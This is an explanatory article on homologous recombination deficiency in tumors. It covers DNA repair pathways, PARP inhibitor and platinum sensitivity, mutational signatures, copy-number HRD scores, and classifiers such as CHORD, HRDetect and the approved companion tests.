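# HRD-Fuse, an AI model that detects hidden DNA repair defects in tumors

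## What is homologous recombination deficiency, and why does it matter in cancer treatment?

On 1 December 2026, the National University of Singapore (NUS) announced HRD-Fuse, an AI model that examines a tumor's whole genome for homologous recombination deficiency (HRD). Cells with HRD have lost their accurate way of repairing DNA when both strands break. According to NUS's *Harnessing AI to decode tumour DNA and predict treatment response*, tumors with HRD often respond to platinum chemotherapy and PARP inhibitors, a newer class of drugs, but existing tools can miss a substantial share of these tumors.

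### Two ways to repair a double-strand break

DNA has two strands, and each carries enough information to rebuild the other. A break in one strand is a fairly small problem because the intact strand holds the chromosome together and guides the repair. A double-strand break cuts both and leaves two loose ends. Radiation and some chemicals cause these breaks. They also occur when a cell copying its DNA before division reaches an unrepaired single-strand break. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Resistance to PARP Inhibitors in BRCA-Mutated Cancers*, describe double-strand breaks as particularly toxic because inaccurate repair can delete stretches of DNA or attach part of one chromosome to another.

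The simplest way to repair broken DNA is end joining, in which proteins connect the loose ends directly without using the original sequence as a guide. It can happen at any stage of the cell cycle. End joining loses some DNA letters, and it may connect the wrong ends if the cell has several breaks at once. In a variant called microhomology-mediated end joining, the cell pairs short runs of matching letters near the two ends, typically 2 to 20 letters long, and discards the DNA between them.

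Homologous recombination repairs broken DNA by copying an intact version of the same sequence. Before a cell divides, it duplicates each chromosome, and the two copies, called sister chromatids, lie close together. If one breaks, the cell can use the other as a template to restore the original sequence. Without a sister chromatid, there is usually no suitable template, so homologous recombination works mainly between DNA copying and cell division. *Sensitizing Colorectal Cancer to PARP Inhibitors* explains that before this period, cells rely mostly on end joining, which reconnects the broken ends.

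Five genes recur in research on HRD, and each shares its name with the protein it encodes. BRCA1 acts early, helping enzymes trim back one strand on each side of the break, which leaves the other as a single-stranded tail. It also counteracts proteins that would shield the ends and favor end joining. The protective protein RPA coats the tail. PALB2 then links BRCA1 to BRCA2, which replaces the RPA with RAD51. Many RAD51 molecules form a filament along the tail, and this filament finds the matching sequence on the sister chromatid and inserts the tail there so that copying can begin.

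RAD51C, a relative of RAD51, helps build that filament. In *Cryo-EM visualization of RAD51 filament assembly*, Greenhough, Galanti and colleagues (2026) found RAD51C in two different four-protein complexes. One loads RAD51 onto the RPA-coated tail. The other also promotes assembly, but then remains as a stable cap on one end of the filament.

The order of these steps affects how easily a cell can recover. A cell without BRCA1 may regain some homologous recombination if it also loses the proteins that shield the broken ends, because trimming can then proceed without BRCA1. Guo and colleagues note that losing these proteins generally does little for a cell without BRCA2, which still cannot load RAD51 effectively.

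### How a tumor loses accurate repair

Every cell starts with two copies of each of these genes, and one working copy is usually enough for the pathway to function. HRD therefore generally requires the loss of both copies, called biallelic loss. People who inherit a harmful BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutation have one faulty copy in every cell. Their tumors usually lose the working copy too, according to *Cytotoxic and targeted therapy for BRCA1/2-driven cancers*, while most of their healthy tissue keeps it. In other patients, both faults arise in the tumor itself.

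Nguyen, Martens and colleagues (2020), in *Pan-cancer landscape of homologous recombination deficiency*, worked out how often each route occurs. They used whole-genome sequencing (WGS), which reads nearly all of a sample's DNA, and built CHORD, a classifier, or program that assigns each sample to a class. CHORD labeled 310 of 5,122 patients (6%) as having a tumor with HRD. The rest were HR-proficient, meaning that homologous recombination still worked.

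The team then searched the 310 tumors for a cause of HRD. In 184, they found biallelic loss, meaning that both copies of a gene were disabled or missing. The gene was BRCA2 in 117 patients, BRCA1 in 54, PALB2 in 7 and RAD51C in 6. Most often, a small harmful mutation had disabled one copy and the tumor had lost the stretch of chromosome carrying the other (loss of heterozygosity). The small mutation was inherited in 33% of the 310 patients and acquired in 14%. In another 10%, the tumor had deleted both copies, as had 33% of prostate cancers with HRD.

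That left 126 patients, about 40%, without clear biallelic loss of any of the four genes. In 109 of them, the tumor had a damaged or missing copy of one of those genes, so something the sequencing did not detect may have silenced the other copy. Nguyen and colleagues suspected promoter methylation but had no methylation data to check. A promoter is the stretch of DNA where the cell begins to read a gene. Chemical tags called methyl groups can attach to it and switch the gene off without changing the DNA sequence.

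Xu, Liddell and colleagues (2024), in *High-level tumour methylation of BRCA1 and RAD51C*, looked for these tags in 7,619 primary tumors of 23 types. They found BRCA1 methylation in 12.4% of high-grade serous ovarian cancers, the most common serious form of the disease, and in 1.8% of breast cancers. Walmsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the therapeutic scope of PARP inhibitors in breast cancer*, give a much higher estimate of 9–14% for breast cancer. The mix of patients may explain part of the gap, since Xu and colleagues found the tags concentrated in one subtype, basal breast cancer.

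The amount of methylation matters as well as its presence. Xu and colleagues detected RAD51C methylation in 6.1% of stomach cancers, but the level was low in 15 of those 22 tumors, which suggests that some copies of the gene were unmethylated. Tumors with low methylation mostly lacked the genomic features of HRD. In laboratory-grown stomach cancer cells, the one line with heavy methylation throughout the RAD51C promoter was more sensitive to the PARP inhibitor olaparib than the partly methylated lines. A single cell line is weak evidence, but *Methylation of all BRCA1 copies predicts response to the PARP inhibitor rucaparib* reports a similar pattern for BRCA1. Human ovarian tumors growing in mice responded unevenly to rucaparib although all had some BRCA1 methylation, and methylation of every copy predicted a response.

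Tumors can also lose BRCA1 methylation. Xu and colleagues found several tumors with fairly low BRCA1 methylation but strong genomic evidence of HRD, and suggest that BRCA1 was once more methylated in these tumors. *BRCAness, DNA gaps, and gain and loss of PARP inhibitor–induced synthetic lethality* (Li and Zou, 2024) lists the loss of BRCA1 methylation among the ways tumors become resistant to PARP inhibitors.

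### What a BRCA test misses

When Nguyen and colleagues published their study, clinics looked for HRD mainly by testing patients for inherited BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutations. Only about 30% of the patients CHORD labeled as having HRD carried such a mutation. A test of inherited DNA cannot detect a mutation that arose in the tumor.

Sequencing the tumor's own BRCA genes closes only part of the gap, because it leaves out PALB2 and RAD51C, and ordinary sequencing does not detect methylation. It can also miss the deletion of both copies of a BRCA gene, because a biopsy usually includes some normal cells, and their intact copies are then the only ones sequenced. *Genetic and epigenetic profiling of BRCA1/2 in ovarian tumors* reports small harmful BRCA mutations in about 20% of ovarian tumors and a copy-number change (a gain or loss of copies of a stretch of DNA) or promoter methylation in roughly another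 10%. Searching for small mutations alone would therefore miss about a third of the tumors with a fault in these two genes.

A tumor with a BRCA mutation can also have a repair deficiency caused by something else. One patient in Nguyen and colleagues' data had a well-known harmful mutation in BRCA1, and under standard practice a laboratory would have stopped testing there. But the tumor had kept its other copy of BRCA1 and lost both copies of BRCA2, and its pattern of mutations matched BRCA2 loss.

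Testing more genes helps only to a limited extent. CHEK2 is part of the wider repair network, but Walmsley and colleagues cite work showing that tumors without it do not have the mutation patterns of HRD. A mutated repair gene is a reason to suspect HRD, but how strong a reason depends on which gene is mutated and whether a working copy remains.

The shortfall is probably larger in some cancers than in others. Witz, Dardare and colleagues (2025), in *Homologous recombination deficiency (HRD) testing landscape*, report inherited BRCA mutations in 15% of ovarian cancers, about 7% of breast and pancreatic cancers, and 1.5% of prostate cancers. CHORD found HRD in 52% of primary ovarian cancers, 24% of primary breast cancers and 13% of metastatic prostate cancers. The two sets of figures come from different groups of patients, so subtracting one from the other would not give a precise measure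 of the shortfall. CHORD learned to recognize HRD from tumors that had lost BRCA1 or BRCA2, and its labels are predictions, so some of the 126 unexplained cases may be errors.

### Why the drugs hit these tumors harder

PARP inhibitors exploit synthetic lethality, in which a cell can survive losing either of two functions but not both. Li and Zou trace the idea to the fly geneticist Calvin Bridges in 1922. Its best-known use in cancer dates from 2005, when two research groups showed that cells without working BRCA1 or BRCA2 are extremely sensitive to drugs that block PARP. The tumor has already lost one function, accurate repair of double-strand breaks, and the drug removes the other.

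The enzyme PARP1 detects breaks in a single strand of DNA. It binds to the damaged spot and builds chains of a small molecule, which loosen the surrounding DNA and bring in repair proteins. The chains that PARP1 attaches to itself also help it let go of the DNA afterwards. A PARP inhibitor stops the chain-building, so single-strand breaks stay open longer and PARP1 may remain stuck to them.

When the cell copies its DNA, the copying machinery runs into the open break or the stuck enzyme, which can cause a double-strand break. This happens in healthy cells too, but they can use the sister chromatid to repair the damage and carry on. A cell with HRD has to rely on error-prone repair, so it collects deletions and wrongly joined chromosomes and is much more likely to die. In patients who inherited a BRCA mutation, most normal tissue is protected in the same way as healthy cells because its cells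 still have one working copy of the gene.

Researchers still disagree about which part of this sequence kills the cells. Li and Zou give two reasons to suspect the stuck enzyme. The drugs that trap PARP most strongly also kill BRCA-deficient cells most effectively, and mutations in PARP1 can make such cells resistant. A more recent study instead attributes the deaths to collisions between the machinery that copies DNA and the machinery that reads genes, which PARP1 normally helps to prevent. Other experiments point to gaps, short single-stranded stretches left behind in newly copied DNA. BRCA1 and BRCA2 help to prevent and protect these gaps, and PARP inhibitors make them more numerous or longer-lasting. Li and Zou think that several of these mechanisms may operate together. If so, a test for HRD captures much, but not all, of what makes a tumor sensitive, which would fit their observation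 that only about half of patients with BRCA mutations respond.

The selectivity also depends on dose. *Schlafen 11 further sensitizes BRCA-deficient cells to PARP inhibitors* reports that the difference between BRCA-deficient and HR-proficient cells is clear at around 100 nanomolar olaparib, but that the drug also harms HR-proficient tumors at concentrations 10 to 250 times higher.

Platinum drugs such as cisplatin and carboplatin are older and less selective. They bind to DNA and form crosslinks, which are chemical bridges between letters. About 90% of cisplatin's damage consists of bridges between neighboring letters on the same strand, according to *Differential contributory roles of nucleotide excision and homologous recombination repair*. Cells mostly remove these through nucleotide excision repair, which does not need BRCA1 or BRCA2. Only 1–2% of the damage links the two strands. These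 rare crosslinks matter most for HRD, because the strands have to separate before the cell can copy them.

A cell needs several repair systems at once to remove a crosslink between DNA strands, and *Platinum Resistance in Ovarian Cancer* includes homologous recombination among them. Removing the crosslink is thought to involve a double-strand break, which an HR-proficient cell can repair accurately but a cell with HRD cannot. Newer work suggests that single-stranded gaps may also contribute, as they may with PARP inhibitors. Platinum has a narrower margin of safety than PARP inhibitors because it damages the DNA of healthy cells from the outset. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BRCA1/2 Reversion Mutations and Cancer Therapy Resistance*, name harm to normal tissue as a limit on the dose patients can take.

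Because both classes of drug exploit the same weakness, a single change can make a tumor resistant to both. Qi and colleagues describe how this can happen through reversion mutations, which repair the effect of an earlier mutation. For example, if a small deletion in BRCA2 disrupts how the rest of the gene is read, another change nearby can correct the reading. Reversion mutations occur in BRCA1, BRCA2, PALB2 and RAD51C.

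### What the accuracy figures mean

HRD classifiers commonly give each tumor a score, and a cutoff turns the score into a positive or negative result. CHORD's cutoff is an estimated 50% probability of HRD. The table shows invented results for 1,000 tumors of mixed types. Sixty of them have HRD, which is about the share that Nguyen and colleagues found.

| | Tumor has HRD | Tumor is HR-proficient |
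|---|---|---|
| **Positive result** | 54 (true positives) | 47 (false positives) |
| **Negative result** | 6 (false negatives) | 893 (true negatives) |

Sensitivity is the share of tumors with HRD that the test detects, which here is 54 of 60, or 90%. Specificity is the share of HR-proficient tumors that it correctly calls negative, which is 893 of 940, or 95%. For a patient with a positive result, the more relevant number is the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. Here it is 54 of 101, or 53%. If a test with the same sensitivity and specificity were used on 1,000 ovarian cancers, half of them with HRD, the positive predictive value would rise to 95% because there would be fewer HR-proficient tumors to produce false positives.

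Moving the cutoff trades sensitivity against specificity, so developers often report summary measures that cover every cutoff. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen tumor with HRD above a randomly chosen HR-proficient one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC means the same thing whether HRD is rare or common in the group, as *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) emphasizes.

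AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes positive predictive value (precision) across all levels of sensitivity (recall). A perfect score is again 1, but the baseline for random guessing is the share of positive cases in the group, as *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) explains. That baseline would be 0.06 for the mixed tumors above and 0.5 for the ovarian ones. *Graph Neural Networks in Multi-Omics Cancer Research* (2025) reflects a common preference for AUPRC when positive cases are rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* rejects this preference as a general rule because AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes among the highest-scoring samples, which may not be the mistakes that matter for the decision.

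When Nguyen and colleagues tested CHORD by cross-validation on its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.98 but an AUPRC of 0.87. Only 124 of the 2,026 tumors had HRD, so 0.87 is far above the random-guess baseline of 0.06. The same AUPRC would be a much weaker result if half the tumors had HRD, so an AUPRC is hard to judge unless developers also report how common HRD was among the tumors they tested.

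## What traces does the defect leave in a tumor's DNA?

Cells with HRD repair double-strand breaks inaccurately, and their descendants inherit the resulting mutations. Geneticists call these lasting changes genomic scars. Scars can reveal HRD whatever its cause, including promoter methylation. They remain even if the tumor later regains homologous recombination.

A single mutation is weak evidence because many processes could have produced it. Researchers therefore look for mutational signatures, each a characteristic mix of mutations produced by one cause. The standard reference is COSMIC, the Catalogue of Somatic Mutations in Cancer, which numbers signatures within each class of mutation, including single-base substitutions (SBS), small insertions and deletions (ID), structural variants (SV) and copy-number changes (CN). Everall, Tapinos and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive repertoire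 of the chromosomal alteration and mutational signatures*, analyzed about 371 million mutations in 10,983 tumors of 16 types. They described 134 signatures across these four classes and a fifth, changes to two neighboring DNA letters.

### How researchers extract signatures

A tumor's mutations usually come from several processes at once, such as aging, tobacco smoke and faulty repair, but sequencing shows only the total. To separate the processes, researchers count each type of mutation in many tumors and apply non-negative matrix factorization, which looks for two smaller tables that multiply to give roughly the observed one:

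**mutation counts ≈ signatures × exposures**

A signature is a list of proportions, one for each type of mutation, that add up to 1. An exposure is the number of mutations a signature contributed to a particular tumor. The invented example below has three types of mutation, two signatures and two tumors.

| Mutation type | Signature A | Signature B | Count in tumor 1 | Count in tumor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
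| Type 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 200 | 200 |
| Type 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 50 | 100 |
| Type 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 50 | 100 |

In tumor 1, signature A contributed 100 mutations and signature B contributed 200. The count for type 1 is 0.4 × 100 + 0.8 × 200 = 200, and the counts for types 2 and 3 are each 0.3 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 50. In tumor 2, signature A contributed 300 mutations and signature B contributed 100. Both tumors have 200 mutations of type 1, but most come from signature B in tumor 1 and from signature A in tumor 2.

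A real program starts with only the counts. It fills the signature and exposure tables with random values, then repeatedly adjusts them to bring their product closer to the observed counts. "Non-negative" means no value can fall below zero, since a process cannot contribute fewer than zero mutations. Different starting values can give different answers, so researchers run the program many times and average the signatures that recur. They also choose how many signatures to look for. A larger number fits the counts more closely but may produce signatures that do not recur from run to run.

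For a new tumor, researchers often take the signatures from a catalog and estimate only the exposures, so the result depends on which signatures the catalog contains. Everall and colleagues found that mixtures of other signatures could closely reproduce 42 of the 64 substitution signatures in COSMIC, so several sets of exposures may fit the same tumor about equally well. Detecting HRD doesn't require extracting signatures. CHORD uses the proportions of different mutation types directly, and Nguyen and colleagues found that a version based on signatures performed about as well.

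### Single-letter substitutions

A substitution replaces one DNA letter with another. There are six kinds, such as C to T, because a change on one strand is counted together with the matching change on the other. Researchers also record the letter on each side of the substitution, which gives 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 types. According to COSMIC's *Mutational Signatures* (2026), the signature SBS3 is strongly associated with BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutations and with BRCA1 promoter methylation in breast, ovarian and pancreatic cancers. Experiments in chicken cells support HRD as the cause of SBS3.

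Most of these substitutions probably arise when the cell copies damaged DNA, rather than when it repairs breaks badly. Homologous recombination proteins normally help the cell copy past damaged letters by using the sister chromatid as a guide. Without them, the cell relies more on translesion synthesis, in which specialized enzymes copy across the damage and often insert the wrong letter. *BRCA1 deficiency specific base substitution mutagenesis is dependent on translesion synthesis* reports that removing individual translesion enzymes from BRCA1-deficient cells reduced the number of substitutions. The substitutions were also mostly scattered through the genome, whereas errors from break repair would be likely to cluster. They looked the same whether cells lacked BRCA1, BRCA2 or a relative of RAD51, so SBS3 can indicate HRD but can't identify the gene responsible.

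*Association of BRCA1- and BRCA2-deficiency with mutation burden* reports the share of substitutions that researchers attributed to this signature in breast cancers with whole-genome data. The median was 60% in BRCA1-deficient tumors, 41% in BRCA2-deficient tumors and zero in the rest. When the researchers counted only mutations in exons, the small part of the genome that mostly encodes proteins, the first two figures fell to 39% and 20%.

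In an individual tumor, SBS3 is harder to measure because its profile is flat, with many mutation types in similar proportions. Suppose another flat signature, C, has the proportions 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. A tumor with 100 mutations each from signatures A and C would have counts of 70, 70 and 60. If A contributed 150 and C contributed 50, the counts would be 75, 65 and 60. Chance could easily produce a difference of five mutations. With the more peaked signature B in place of C, the same shift would lower the first count from 120 to 100, which is easier to detect.

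SBS3 is often confused with SBS5, another flat signature, which accumulates with age in most cancers. In *Etiology-guided mutational signature learning from DNA repair knockouts in cell lines*, Goossens, Tepeli and colleagues (2026) fitted the COSMIC signatures to breast tumors and found little SBS3. The amount they found was not significantly associated with mutations in any repair gene they tested. They suspect that the fitting program assigned some SBS3 mutations to similar or flat signatures. Their data covered only exons, which left fewer mutations to work with.

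Goossens and colleagues also tried to learn signatures from cells in which the defect was already known. They used sequencing data from human stem cells in which other researchers had disabled both copies of one repair gene at a time, 42 genes in all, and then grown the cells for 15 days. Nine of these gene knockouts produced mutation patterns distinct enough to use. Standard factorization ignores which gene is missing, so the team added that information to the quantity the program minimizes:

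**total error = reconstruction error + λ × classification error**

The reconstruction error measures how badly the signatures and exposures reproduce the mutation profiles, which are proportions rather than raw counts. The classification error measures how badly the exposures predict which repair pathway is faulty. λ sets the balance between the two errors, and a λ of zero gives standard factorization. The team set λ to 0.1 and looked for five signatures. Using seven signatures gave slightly better validation accuracy, 96.4% against 94.2%, but the signatures varied much more between runs.

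The resulting HRD signature had a cosine similarity of 0.78 to SBS3, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means an identical shape. Among breast tumors, the model identified 11 of the 12 that had mutations in both copies of a homologous recombination gene, missing one that was BRCA1-deficient. Its false positive rate can't be measured from these 12 tumors, and Goossens and colleagues did not try to estimate it because a tumor without a known mutation may still have HRD. The signature also came from cells without EXO1 or RNF168, which are not core homologous recombination genes, so it may reflect problems with double-strand break repair more generally.

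### Small insertions and deletions

Small insertions and deletions usually involve 1 to 50 letters. The ones most closely tied to HRD are microhomology deletions, whose edges share a few identical letters. Microhomology-mediated end joining produces them, as in this invented sequence. Only one strand is shown, and the vertical bar marks a double-strand break.

```
Before the break:  CCTA GACT TTC|GGC GACT AGGC
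After the repair:  CCTA GACT AGGC
```

The letters GACT occur on both sides of the break. Enzymes trim back one strand at each end, leaving two single-stranded tails from opposite strands. The GACT on the left can therefore pair with CTGA, the complement of the GACT on the right. The letters between the paired region and the break hang loose as flaps. Enzymes cut off the flaps, fill any remaining gaps and seal the strands. The cell has lost ten letters: the six between the matching stretches and one copy of GACT. Sequencing cannot show which copy was lost because the result is the same either way.

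The length of the match matters because short matches often arise by chance. Two random letters match about a quarter of the time, while two random four-letter sequences match only about once in 256 tries. ID6, the main HRD signature in this class, consists of deletions of more than five letters with long stretches of microhomology. In CHORD, deletions with at least two matching letters were the most important feature for predicting HRD.

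Another signature, ID8, is much less specific to HRD. It also includes many deletions of more than five letters, but these usually have little or no microhomology. COSMIC suggests that end joining produces most of them. HRD can increase ID8 because a cell that cannot use homologous recombination relies more on end joining. But ID8 also increases with age and may accumulate in normal cells. In a few tumors, it appears with a particular mutation in TOP2A, a gene for an enzyme that untangles DNA.

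Radiotherapy can mimic HRD in this class because even cells with working HR repair many radiation-induced breaks by end joining. Everall and colleagues found higher ID8 in glioblastomas (a type of brain tumor) and head and neck cancers after radiotherapy. In CHORD, Nguyen and colleagues separated deletions with one matching letter from those with longer matches because the longer matches better predicted BRCA1 or BRCA2 loss. They also found that deletions with one matching letter were strongly associated with radiotherapy, so separating them may slightly reduce false positives.

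To test this, the team trained another version of CHORD that grouped all microhomology deletions together. The two versions gave different results for only 14 of 3,715 tumors. Only the combined version classified five of these as having HRD, and all five patients had received radiotherapy, so these may have been false positives. Only the original version classified the other nine as having HRD. Five of those nine patients had also received radiotherapy, although two of the nine tumors had biallelic loss of a BRCA gene.

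Treatment is a greater concern when researchers examine just subclonal mutations, which are present in only some of a tumor's cells and tend to be more recent. With the combined version, 97 tumors appeared to have HRD in their subclonal mutations but not in the mutations shared by all their cells. With the original version, 64 did. Some of these results may be correct, since a tumor that lost homologous recombination late would have had little time to accumulate scars.

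### Structural variants

Structural variants are large rearrangements of DNA. A typical one in tumors without BRCA1 is a short tandem duplication, in which a stretch of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 letters appears twice in a row. It probably arises when DNA copying stalls and restarts slightly behind the point it had reached, so the cell copies the same stretch twice. Error-prone joining then leaves the extra copy next to the original.

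COSMIC's *Mutational Signatures* (2025) groups duplications of 1–100 kilobases into signature SV3 and statistically associates them with HRD. CHORD mainly uses the shorter ones, of 1–10 kilobases, to distinguish BRCA1-type from BRCA2-type HRD. Of the 310 patients it labeled as having HRD, it classified 118 as BRCA1-type and 192 as BRCA2-type. BRCA2-type tumors generally lack the excess of short duplications, and their HRD is visible mainly in deletions. Some are the small microhomology deletions described above. Others are larger, up to about 10 kilobases, and form signature SV5, which Everall and colleagues also attribute to HRD.

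Tumors that had lost PALB2 or RAD51C also had the BRCA2 pattern. This fits the order of repair, since PALB2, BRCA2 and RAD51C all help to load RAD51 after BRCA1 has begun its work. The BRCA1 pattern may therefore reflect the loss of something BRCA1 does separately from loading RAD51. Because losing PALB2, BRCA2 or RAD51C leaves the same pattern, a classifier cannot use structural variants to tell which of the three a tumor has lost.

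Duplications can also arise without HRD. Wong, Korsakova and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling copy number-based genome instability patterns in breast cancer*, found that processes resembling tandem duplication often add copies of ERBB2, ESR1 and CCND1, genes that can drive breast cancer when overactive. The length and number of duplications across the genome are therefore more informative about HRD than the presence of a single duplication.

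The software that detects the variants can also affect the result. Nguyen and colleagues ran CHORD on published lists of mutations from a set of primary breast cancers, and it classified some BRCA1-deficient tumors as HR-proficient. When they detected the mutations again with the software used for CHORD's training data, the estimated probability of HRD rose in several of these tumors, and CHORD reclassified one as HR-deficient.

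### Copy-number changes

When a cell joins the wrong pieces of DNA, its daughter cells can receive too many or too few copies of long stretches of a chromosome. Researchers commonly measure this damage in three ways. de Luca, Newell and colleagues (2020), in *Using whole-genome sequencing data to derive the homologous recombination deficiency scores*, define them as follows:

- **Loss of heterozygosity** means that only one parent's version of a stretch of DNA remains. The measure counts stretches longer than 15 million letters (15 megabases) but shorter than a whole chromosome.
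- **Telomeric allelic imbalance** means that a tumor has unequal numbers of copies from the two parents in a stretch that reaches the end of a chromosome, called the telomere, but does not cover the entire chromosome.
- **Large-scale transitions** are points where the copy number changes between neighboring segments that are each at least 10 megabases long.

The next table shows an invented chromosome of 130 megabases.

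| Position (megabases) | Copies from the mother | Copies from the father |
|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | 1 | 1 |
| 40–70 | 2 | 0 |
| 70–130 | 2 | 1 |

The middle segment counts as one loss of heterozygosity because the father's version is gone, even though the tumor still has the usual two copies. The last segment has an imbalance and reaches the telomere, so it counts as one telomeric allelic imbalance. The boundaries at 40 and 70 megabases count as two large-scale transitions, which brings the total for this chromosome to 4. Adding the totals for all the chromosomes gives the HRD score, and a common cutoff for HRD is 42.

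*Delineation of the heterogeneity underlying genomic instability in hereditary breast cancers* reports that changes longer than 10 megabases became steadily more common as HRD scores rose, while shorter ones were frequent even in tumors with low scores. This supports the emphasis on long segments, although part of the relationship arises because the score counts mostly long segments.

The score can be unreliable near the cutoff. De Luca and colleagues calculated it for 67 breast cancers, once from WGS and once from an array, an older technology that measures DNA at selected positions. The scores were closely correlated, but the two methods put five tumors on opposite sides of the cutoff. One of these tumors had biallelic loss of BRCA2 and scored 43 from the array but 41 from WGS. Its small deletions and substitution signatures both indicated HRD, which supported the array result.

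Researchers can also extract signatures from copy-number changes. COSMIC sorts DNA segments into 48 categories by their length, the number of copies and whether both parents' versions remain. The signature most closely linked to HRD is CN17. COSMIC reports that it is associated with losses of BRCA1, BRCA2 and PALB2, and with BRCA1 methylation in breast cancer. CN17 is most strongly associated with the HRD score, but this is weaker evidence because both are derived from the same copy-number data.

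CN17 may have causes other than HRD. Hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that is common inside tumors, can reduce homologous recombination, and CN17 is more common in hypoxic tumors. According to COSMIC, some of the CN17 in these tumors may be separate from true HRD. COSMIC also reports that CN17 appeared in a minority of computer simulations of highly unstable chromosomes. CN18, a signature of unknown cause, also rises with both HRD scores and hypoxia.

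General copy-number signatures may also combine patterns that differ within a particular cancer. In a 2026 study, a team led by Jason Pitt at the Cancer Science Institute of Singapore (CSI Singapore), part of NUS, looked for signatures in breast cancer alone. CSI Singapore's *An Analytic Framework Characterizes the Biological Processes* reports eight signatures in nearly 2,800 genomes from two public collections, TCGA and METABRIC. The team separated some broad signatures into more specific ones and distinguished the effects of BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutations.

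In an earlier summary of the project, Wong and colleagues reported that several signatures occurred alongside the loss of BRCA1 or BRCA2, but their activity differed depending on which gene was lost. This suggests that copy-number data, like structural variants, contain some information about the cause of HRD. Other signatures corresponded to relatively stable genomes, including some that had doubled entirely. One was associated with chromothripsis-like patterns, in which a chromosome appears to have shattered and rejoined in the wrong order. CSI Singapore suggests that the eight signatures could improve HRD detection, but the team still has to test whether they predict patients' responses to targeted drugs.

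### Combining evidence from different classes

Since each class has its own look-alikes, agreement between classes is stronger evidence than a single signature. Everall and colleagues counted a tumor as having HRD if it had at least two of SBS3, ID6 and CN17. This rule excluded most of the bladder cancers with CN17. Of 296 bladder cancers, 88 had CN17, but only 23 tumors met the rule in all cancer types other than breast, ovary, lung, uterus and sarcoma combined. At least 65 of those 88 must therefore have lacked both SBS3 and ID6.

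Of the 10,983 tumors, 640 met the rule, or about 6%, the same share that CHORD found in a different set of patients. But Everall and colleagues found HRD in 30% of ovarian cancers and 17% of breast cancers, while CHORD found it in 52% and 24% of primary tumors of those types. The difference in patients may explain some of this gap. The choice of rule may explain more, because if a program assigns a tumor's SBS3 mutations to SBS5, that tumor needs both ID6 and CN17 to count as having HRD.

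## How did earlier tests look for the defect?

The HRD tests that US regulators have approved examine the BRCA genes and large copy-number changes, which a laboratory can measure without reading the whole genome. Since 2017, research groups have also trained classifiers that detect HRD by combining large-scale damage with much smaller mutations.

### Approved copy-number tests

According to Witz and colleagues, two HRD tests had approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in early 2025. They were myChoice CDx, from Myriad Genetics, and FoundationOne CDx, from Foundation Medicine. "CDx" stands for companion diagnostic, a test that helps doctors decide whether a patient should receive a particular drug. Both tests use tumor tissue preserved in formalin and paraffin, the usual way of storing biopsies. Both can give a positive result based on either a harmful BRCA mutation or enough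 copy-number damage.

myChoice CDx measures the damage with the HRD score, which sums three kinds of copy-number change and runs from 0 to 100. A tumor counts as having HRD if it scores at least 42 or has a harmful mutation in BRCA1 or BRCA2. A tumor with a BRCA mutation and a score of 10 is therefore positive, while a tumor with intact BRCA genes and a score of 41 is HR-proficient. The test does not look for the deletion of an entire BRCA gene, although a tumor that lost BRCA2 in this way may still score above 42.

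Other tests use the same three measures with different cutoffs. CeGaT, a German company, reports HRD at scores of 30 or higher, and a test from researchers in Leuven, Belgium, uses a cutoff of 56. Witz and colleagues suggest that 33 would be a better myChoice cutoff for veliparib, a PARP inhibitor, based on results from the VELIA ovarian cancer trial. A score of 42 is therefore a practical cutoff for a particular test and particular drugs, not the point at which homologous recombination stops working.

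FoundationOne CDx sequences 324 genes and estimates the percentage of the genome with loss of heterozygosity. It classifies a tumor as having HRD if this figure is at least 16% or if a BRCA gene has a harmful mutation. Because the test measures total length, it can rank tumors differently from myChoice. In a genome of 3,000 megabases, for example, one tumor might have eight stretches of 60 megabases and another might have 30 stretches of 16 megabases. Both add up to 480 megabases, or 16%, so FoundationOne CDx would treat the tumors alike. In myChoice, loss of heterozygosity would add 8 points to the first tumor's score and 30 to the second's.

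FoundationOne CDx needs a sample with at least 35% tumor cells to give a conclusive percentage, because DNA from normal cells hides the loss. The test can also miss some large deletions and rearrangements in the BRCA genes, which causes false negatives in about 5% of patients with ovarian cancer.

Eligibility for a drug does not always depend on a positive HRD result. When doctors use FoundationOne CDx to choose patients with advanced ovarian cancer for olaparib, they consider only the BRCA result. In advanced prostate cancer, a harmful mutation in any of 14 repair genes qualifies a patient for the drug. One of these genes is CHEK2, whose loss does not usually leave the scars of HRD.

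Foundation Medicine also built a classifier called HRDsig. It uses machine learning on hundreds of copy-number features instead of relying on one percentage, according to *Partially functional hypomorphic missense variants in BRCA2 are reduced penetrance pathogenic variants*.

### HRDetect

Copy-number tests ignore substitutions and small deletions outside the genes they sequence. *HRDetect is a predictor of BRCA1 and BRCA2 deficiency based on mutational-signatures* (Davies, Glodzik and colleagues, 2017) introduced HRDetect, a classifier that combines both kinds of mutation with structural variants and the HRD score. HRDetect became a standard comparison for later methods.

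The team worked with the whole genomes of 560 breast cancers. They first trained the model on 22 tumors that had an inherited BRCA mutation and had lost the other copy of the gene, with 235 tumors without BRCA faults for comparison. This version missed six other tumors that lacked BRCA1, giving them probabilities between 0.006 and 0.64. Davies and colleagues attributed the misses to too few examples, since only five of the 22 training tumors lacked BRCA1. They then found more tumors in the same collection that had lost both copies of a BRCA gene or had BRCA1 methylation, and retrained the model on 77 deficient tumors and 234 comparison tumors.

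The comparison tumors made the task easier than it would be in a hospital. Davies and colleagues had hand-picked them because their genomes looked stable, but many HR-proficient tumors have unstable genomes for other reasons.

The final model has six inputs. A larger weight gives an input more influence on the score.

| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| Microhomology deletions | 2.398 |
| Substitution signature SBS3 | 1.611 |
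| Tandem duplications, mostly under 10 kilobases | 1.153 |
| Deletions under 100 kilobases | 0.847 |
| HRD score | 0.667 |
| Substitution signature SBS8 | 0.091 |

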